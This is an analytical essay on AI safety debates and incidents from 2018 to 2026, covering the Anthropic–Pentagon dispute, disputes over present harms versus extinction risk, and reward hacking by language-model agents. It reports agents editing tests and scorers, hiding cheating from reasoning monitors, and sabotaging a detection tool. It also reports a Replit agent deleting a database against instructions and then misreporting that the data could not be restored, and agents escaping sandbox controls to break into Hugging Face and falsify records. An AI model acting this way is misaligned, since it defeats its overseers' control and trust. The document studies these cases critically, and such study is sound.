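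Amodei refused in February, giving different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that does not depend on how well the software works. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but it did not accept.

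Anthropic therefore objects to these weapons almost entirely because of the risk of accidents. Amodei also wrote that machines cannot exercise the judgement of trained troops and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist, but he presented these too as current shortcomings. He did not raise Sparrow's objection that nobody could fairly be held responsible. This makes his position easier for an army to accept in principle, but also temporary, because his objections would no longer apply once the systems were good enough. In his statement, he gave no error rates and did not specify how reliable a system would have to be. The simulated crises give some support to his doubts about language models, though they test strategic advice, not target recognition.

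The government holds that private companies should not be able to constrain lawful military action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label never before publicly applied to an American company. In court, the Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude's behavior uncertain and could disable military systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The opinion site PJ Media, in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

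This concern is also about reliability, because a system that refuses a lawful task may harm a commander as much as one that performs it badly. But the department could address the concern by choosing another supplier, as Rita Lin, the federal judge in California, pointed out in March when she temporarily blocked the designation. In August she ruled the designation "illegal and baseless" under a law that defines supply-chain risk mainly in terms of sabotage by adversaries.

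The Pentagon had also used a second, broader law, and on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 in its favour on that one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions the military needed.

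After that ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in defence work, while the rest of the government could still buy it. The California ruling stayed in force for the other designation, and Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. Neither ruling depended on whether language models are reliable enough to select targets, and the Pentagon can still buy models from companies that accept any lawful use.

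## 2018 to 2025: the dispute over present harms and catastrophic risk

While diplomats debated weapons, AI researchers argued about which of the technology's dangers deserved attention first. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described one faction of "presentists", who wanted people to attend to existing and near-term AI, and another of "futurists", who were more concerned with later, far more capable systems. Baum hoped to reconcile them through their shared interest in AI. In 2023, the two factions were arguing in open letters and newspapers.

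### Priority or distraction?

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had led the 2016 paper that urged researchers to study accidents without relying on extreme scenarios.

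The statement gives no reasons, but the usual argument for giving extinction priority starts from the size of the loss. With eight billion people alive, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in eight million saves as many lives on average as one that is certain to save 1,000 people. But nobody can measure whether a research programme lowers the chance by that much, or at all. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Unlike a crash rate, that figure is based on opinions rather than a record of past events.

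In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, who had warned about large language models in "Stochastic Parrots" (2021), replied through the institute that Gebru founded (DAIR 2023). They called the letter's dangers hypothetical and said it ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They blamed this on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future.

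Part of this objection is that the "powerful digital minds" in the letter are imaginary. Gebru and her colleagues also argued that describing software as a mind leads people to trust its output and to hold the machine responsible instead of its builders, an argument that would stand even if such machines were possible. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to make clear when people are seeing synthetic media.

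Few of the harms on their list are accidents. A company that trains a model on artists' work without permission does so deliberately, and power can become concentrated even if every program works as intended. The best-known statements on both sides therefore contained little about failures such as a hospital program that misses sepsis.

Other critics objected to the attention given to catastrophic risk. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a letter to the journal *Science* that July, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Technology companies were cutting many kinds of staff in those months, so the timing, though suggestive,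 does not show that these cuts funded the investment in AI safety.

### Is the division itself a mistake?

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) rejected the idea that the two sets of concerns are separate subjects. They argued that policies and collaborations developed for present problems could strongly affect responses to later ones. For example, a regulator that learns to obtain and check a robotaxi company's crash recordings will be better prepared to investigate a more dangerous system. They also argued that people working on present problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those working on long-term risks.

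Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four different questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Writers commonly counted self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons as near-term issues and superintelligence as a long-term one. Applying the four questions to particular cases shows how much the two labels hide:

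| Case | AI involved | When the effects occur | How certain they are | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi drives into a closed lane | Existing | At once | Well documented | Local |
| Lending software makes inequality permanent | Existing | Over decades | Partly understood | A society |
| Warning software starts a nuclear war | Existing | At once, then for generations | Speculative | Humanity |
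| A superintelligent machine escapes control | Far more advanced | Permanently | Speculative | Humanity |

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected cases like the second, in which existing systems have lasting effects. They also showed how the labels led people to argue past each other. Oren Etzioni, a co-author of the 1994 file-protecting planner, answered Bostrom's book by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. He and Etzioni actually disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and likely to succeed so far in advance.

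Clearer terms can remove a misunderstanding, but a funder with one grant still has to choose which camp's work to support. *Bridging the gap* proposes that the two camps borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Both could support compulsory incident reports, for instance. Gebru and her colleagues agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. Agreement is harder to reach on a measure that helps only one camp's cause, such as a pause that applies only to future models.

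### Small harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tried to connect present harms and catastrophic risk through their causes. In the "decisive" scenario, which Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates, one very capable system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions weaken a society over many years, until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

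Kasirzadeh divides the process into four stages. First, a disturbance occurs, such as a fault in one program. It spreads to other systems that depend on that program, and they amplify it, for instance by using the program's wrong output as if it were correct. Finally, the damage passes a threshold and the whole network changes abruptly. In an imagined 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has damaged trust in governments, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids.

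Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly a society repairs them. Suppose that, starting from zero, AI adds 5 points of damage a year and institutions repair a tenth of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 50 points, because repairs then equal new damage. If distrust weakens the institutions and they repair only a twentieth, the total rises towards 100 points and passes 80 in the 32nd year. If the society collapses at 80 points, halving the repair rate turns lasting trouble into catastrophe, even though AI adds the same damage each year.

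Kasirzadeh does not estimate the threshold or the rate of repair, so nobody can tell from the theory how close a society is to collapse. Societies have recovered from wars and depressions, and a theory of accumulation has to explain why they would not recover from these harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the narrower claim that existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity. This claim is easier to investigate because researchers can study one link at a time, such as the effect of false information on leaders during a nuclear crisis.

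### Two agendas for technical research

Meanwhile, technical researchers had been combining the subjects in their research plans. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, listed four areas of work: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness and monitoring were already part of DeepMind's 2018 grouping. Alignment concerns building systems that pursue what people value, which is often hard to specify. Systemic safety looks beyond the model to its surroundings, and includes using machine learning to defend computer networks and help institutions make better decisions.

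This agenda connected ordinary reliability to large-scale danger much more explicitly than the 2016 list had. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs could help a hospital and could also warn operators about a dangerous system. Hendrycks worked on both reliability and catastrophic risk. He co-created the benchmark of foggy and blurred photographs in 2019 and, as director of the Center for AI Safety, promoted the extinction statement in 2023.

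Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, has a narrower scope. It deals only with harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and concentrates on two of its four areas of risk:

| Area | Example or definition | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A hacker uses AI to attack vital infrastructure | Central: restrict access to dangerous abilities and monitor their use |
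| Misalignment | An AI gives answers that it knows are wrong but that convince its human overseers | Central: train it under better oversight, and limit the damage if training fails |
| Mistakes | An AI burns out a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance | Outside the scope |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from interactions in which no single person or system is at fault | Outside the scope |

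The plan leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot create. It leaves out mistakes because few would reach the very high bar of severe harm, and because ordinary safety engineering already works well against human error and should work about as well against AI error. The plan briefly recommends four precautions against mistakes: making systems more capable, introducing them in stages, checking their actions with shields, and keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes.

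This is a reasonable division of work for an AI laboratory, but the argument about mistakes assumes that organisations will use the engineering they have. Uber switched off a working emergency brake in its test car. Armed forces also want to use AI in the situations that the last precaution rules out, and a false missile alarm could cause severe harm without any AI "knowing" that it was wrong.

DeepMind argues for acting early mainly because developers cannot wait to observe a severe harm before deciding how to prevent it. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, puts more weight on experience, and points out that aircraft inspection improved over decades as engineers learned from failures. That method works only if society survives the early failures. DeepMind's plan assumes that AI abilities will not make large, sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase,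 so developers can test their methods on each generation before building the next. If that assumption is wrong, MIRI's worry about remedies tested only on weaker systems applies.

### Counting research papers

Critics of extinction talk say it dominates AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, checked this claim against published research. They found 2,666 papers in two databases and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers.

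They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, listed here from the most frequent to the least:

| Risk type | Examples of what the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels, damaged images |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose workings nobody can interpret |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, outdated models |
| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that differ from people's preferences |
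| Unsafe exploration | Learning agents that break safety limits |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs that somebody designed to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distributions | Data that change over time |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction |

According to Kasirzadeh's article, a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy. This is good evidence against equating AI safety research with predictions of doom. The order of the list is less informative because it partly reflects the review's method.

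The search required a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and another word from a list that included terms as common as "model" and "data". Statisticians use "robust" for any method that tolerates noise and outliers, so the search was almost certain to find many papers on that subject. It could miss papers on reward hacking or loss of control that used other words. For the same reason, it may also have missed many papers on the present harms in the dispute, such as racial bias and job losses.

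Peer review also affects how many papers on each topic the literature review can find. Suppose researchers write 100 papers on noisy data and 100 on loss of control. If journals and conferences publish 90 of the papers on noisy data, and all 90 contain a search word, the review can find 90. If they publish 30 of the papers on loss of control, and only half contain a search word, it can find 15. The ratio is then six to one, even though researchers wrote the same number of papers on each topic. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints, company research and discussions on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

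The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Because peer review takes months, the sample contains little research on the language-model agents that later dominated the subject. The review also excluded papers specific to one application and without wider lessons, which probably removed much of the work on particular medical programs and driverless cars.

The categories also overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich's damaged photographs count under noise and outliers, although they test a kind of distributional shift. Papers on agents that tamper with their own reward appear under both lack of control enforcement and undesirable behaviour. The last row therefore does not show that hardly anyone studied misbehaving agents. A count of topics also cannot show why researchers chose them, since someone worried about extinction may work on detecting unfamiliar images.

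### Does fear of extinction displace other fears?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to a control group that saw none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

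The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes, their impact, or some combination of the three. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
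|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

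P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three P values would fall below the usual limit of 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, as expected. The best evidence that they also distracted people from immediate harm is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this fall. A rough calculation from its unadjusted P value suggests that a real fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Across all groups in that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

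The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers ten out of ten, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time and must choose what to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, therefore treats as unresolved whether attention to catastrophic risk draws funding, expertise and regulation away from present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

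*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps that each need evidence. One version holds that such talk creates excitement and investment, which then draw attention away from real harm. But ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, that would not prove that it reduced work on present harms. The paper treats it as more plausible that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from existing problems.

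In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They found that concern rises with subjects closer to daily life, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, and report that message tests with 1,063 people supported this. If they are right, campaigners against catastrophic risk have a practical reason to talk about present harm.

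### Money, staff and policy

Grants offer a more direct test of whether one cause takes resources from another. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, so its yearly support rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work mainly on present harms. These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but they cannot show what the foundations would have given without the alarm about extinction, and some grants may have been in preparation before it began.

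Estimates of staff numbers have similar limits. In "AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025", Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. His estimate covers organisations he identified as part of the field, most of them concerned with advanced AI. It does not include everyone who tests hospital software or investigates robotaxi crashes, so it does not show whether their numbers rose or fell.

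Government policy gives each side some support. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. At the British summit on AI safety a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

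The British change is the clearest case of an institution narrowing its attention as critics had feared, although the government's stated reason was national security and crime. In the United States, both causes lost ground in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, removing its measures on discrimination and its reporting rules for powerful models.

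## 2024 to 2026: reward hacking and unauthorised actions by language-model agents

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care. Avoiding it became much harder once companies trained language models as agents, which act through tools such as a shell or a browser. From 2024, developers increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Much of this training used mathematics and coding tasks, because a program can mark the results.

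### Passing the check

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software, and one faulty program calculates the number of days in February:

`return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28`

The program is wrong for 2100, which is divisible by 4 but is not a leap year. A test catches the error:

`assert february_days(2100) == 28`

The agent earns one point if every test passes and nothing otherwise. The company wants it to add the rule for century years, but the agent could earn the same point by changing the 28 in the test to 29. If the company locks the test file, the agent could still earn the point by adding a line that returns 28 for the year 2100, which would leave 2200 wrong.

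Suppose that honest repairs succeed in 20% of attempts at hard tasks, while editing the test always works. If the agent edits the test in a share p of its attempts, its average reward is:

p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

Reward rises with p, so once the agent has tried editing a test, training makes it do so more often. A monitor can weaken this incentive by catching a share c of the edits and giving them no points. Editing then earns 1 − c on average, and honest repair earns more only if the monitor catches more than 80% of the edits. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so cheating earns more unless the monitor catches every case. Companies rarely set impossible tasks on purpose, but a missing file or a broken tool can make a task impossible.

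### How often models cheat

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It had tested OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, which consists of research problems such as making a program run faster, o3 cheated in about 30% of 128 runs. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 runs. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because models could see the scoring code there. In one case, o3 tampered with the timer to make a slow program appear fast.

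METR then asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. This suggests that better instructions alone would not solve the problem. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate set of tests posted on the forum LessWrong, also found that o3 cheated far more than four other models, often after being told not to. A language model judged those runs, so the exact rates are less certain than the ranking. Other companies' models cheat too. According to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every frontier model it tested for cheating did cheat.

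### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal cheating that is hard to detect from its actions alone. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes one of the company's models, which learned two tricks during training on coding tasks that made tests report success without checking its program. The researchers had GPT-4o, a less capable model, read the records and flag the cheating. GPT-4o caught about 60% of cases when it saw only the agent's actions, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning, where the agent sometimes stated its plan openly.

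The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so an agent lost points if its reasoning mentioned cheating. This reduced cheating at first. With further training, however, the agent still cheated at a substantial rate but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning, and the monitor could no longer detect most of the cheating.

The penalty turned the monitor's verdict into another proxy. An agent could avoid the penalty by repairing the program or by leaving the trick out of its reasoning, and the second was easier on a hard task. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against applying strong training pressure to the written reasoning, even though this leaves some unwanted reasoning uncorrected. Developers can still use the monitor to detect cheating, but this works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing, and other kinds of training might also change that.

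### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat could change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to those methods.

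As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in tests of other kinds of misconduct, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Its tools were on average 65% as effective as those from a model without this training. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned privately about a harmful goal and then gave a friendly answer.

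The researchers' explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which cheating often goes with other bad conduct. Training that rewards cheating may therefore reinforce a general pattern of misconduct along with the particular trick. They tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training on chat questions | Good behaviour in chat, but continued misconduct in many agent tasks |
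| More varied safety training | Less misconduct in agent tasks too |
| Preventing the cheating during training | No spread to other misconduct |
| Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable | Cheating in over 99% of cases, but 75% to 90% less misconduct elsewhere |

The last remedy, which the researchers called inoculation prompting, removes the association between cheating and disobedience. Anthropic said it had started using the technique in training its Claude models. The technique protects against the spread of misconduct, but the company still has to stop the models from cheating when people use them.

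The first row is the most worrying, because a company that tested such a model only in conversation might conclude that it was safe. However, the researchers supplied the descriptions of cheating and picked vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that this kind of spread can happen in realistic training but does not show how often it does.

### Measuring a model that cheats

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate this length.

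When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
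| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A model's estimated horizon can depend heavily on how METR counts cheating. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR excludes those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. On these tasks alone, its horizon would be below, exactly or above 16 hours, respectively. Long tasks have the most influence on estimates for capable models, and excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of these tasks.

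The lowest estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. The highest estimate counts stolen answers as solutions. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It judged, based partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much more capable than its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

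### A deleted database

An agent can also do damage by disobeying instructions, without gaming any test. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. Although he had told it to make no changes without permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then falsely told him that he could not restore the data, which he later recovered.

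Much of what the public knows comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's statements. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Nothing published shows that the agent was pursuing a faulty reward.

The accident closely resembles the one that Weld and Etzioni tried to prevent in 1994, when they designed a planner that could not delete unarchived files. Lemkin relied on a written instruction that the agent might not follow, whereas their rule blocked the action. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. This is a better remedy than a more emphatic instruction because it works even if the agent ignores instructions.

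### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

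OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

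The agents had little to gain from this. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. Any of them could then have submitted its flag and received full marks. ExploitGym's published description includes a second check, on whether an agent obtained the flag through the intended weakness, but OpenAI had never installed it. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected to fail this check, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

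OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online. The two accounts are compatible, since the agents began by looking for answers and continued after they had them. METR's account better explains the later, more damaging part of the attack.

The agents also divided the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and recruiters persuaded agents with little time left to give up their own tasks and gather information for the group. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of actions, although all the examples the investigators found were small trials. Some agents refused to join. Another hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, but went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

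### Why the agents kept trying

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of them as one of the other 700.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks, which would be at least 269, cannot be solved using the intended weakness. If that is right, models must have obtained correct flags for at least 71 of them in some unintended way. The test had probably been rewarding the wrong behaviour before the attack.

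OpenAI found the same problem in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward. Such attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The agents also worked for a long time, some with far more room for reasoning than OpenAI's products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to use the message board.

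These findings fit the simple calculation for impossible tasks, but they do not prove that training caused the attack. OpenAI found the pattern by searching old records with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not examine training. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The broad sequence of events is well supported because Hugging Face and OpenAI had separate records of it, but the agents' motives are less certain.

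### Incidents at Anthropic and the British institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs from its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the earliest case dated from April. All three models mistakenly assumed that they were still in a simulation.

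Anthropic did not notice the break-ins for up to three months. It began its review on 23 July, suspended all cybersecurity tests that day, found the three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Finding them so quickly suggests that the company's records could have revealed the break-ins earlier if somebody had looked.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, according to The Next Web, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. None of the attempts caused real harm, but AISI found "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American's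 *AI agents went rogue again*.

The test conditions explain part of this. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online. That missing instruction is only a partial excuse, because an employee would know without a written rule not to deceive a stranger into running malicious code.

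Ten of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%, involved unauthorised actions, compared with three break-ins in Anthropic's 141,000 runs. This difference does not show that Anthropic's tests were safer, because many of its runs gave the agents no route to the internet, and AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Neither rate predicts what customers will experience, because products have safeguards that these tests left out.

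### Accidents, security failures or an early warning

The Hugging Face attack was an accident by Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it, and it probably happened because the agents had a score to maximise, some of their tasks were impossible, and training had rewarded shortcuts. The CoastRunners boat had behaved the same way ten years earlier, with fewer tools. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. On this reading, developers mainly need better tasks and rewards.

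But "accident" may suggest that the agents made an innocent mistake. Transcripts published a month after the same Fortune article contradict its claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent wrote that the activity was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, this would count as misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agent had recognised that it might lack permission. Written reasoning provides some of the evidence for telling the two apart, though it may not reflect everything that drives a model's behaviour. Anthropic's three cases look more like mistakes, because the models had misjudged where they were.

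There is also a strong argument that the attack was a security failure. OpenAI had several opportunities to stop it, as its reports show:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to ExploitGym agents, but advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused, and then rebuilds the affected service |
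| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts a wider investigation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company was not running its monitors for written reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI could have stopped the run in June without any advance in AI safety research.

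Those figures come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitors after studying this incident. The monitors may perform worse on behaviour nobody has seen before. Even with better containment, the model would still attack other systems whenever it found a gap. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The case for treating the attack as early evidence of catastrophe is that, to raise their scores, the agents acquired access and credentials useful for many purposes, recruited one another and tampered with the records of their work. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Separately, METR's *Progress Report* (2026)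 concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge.

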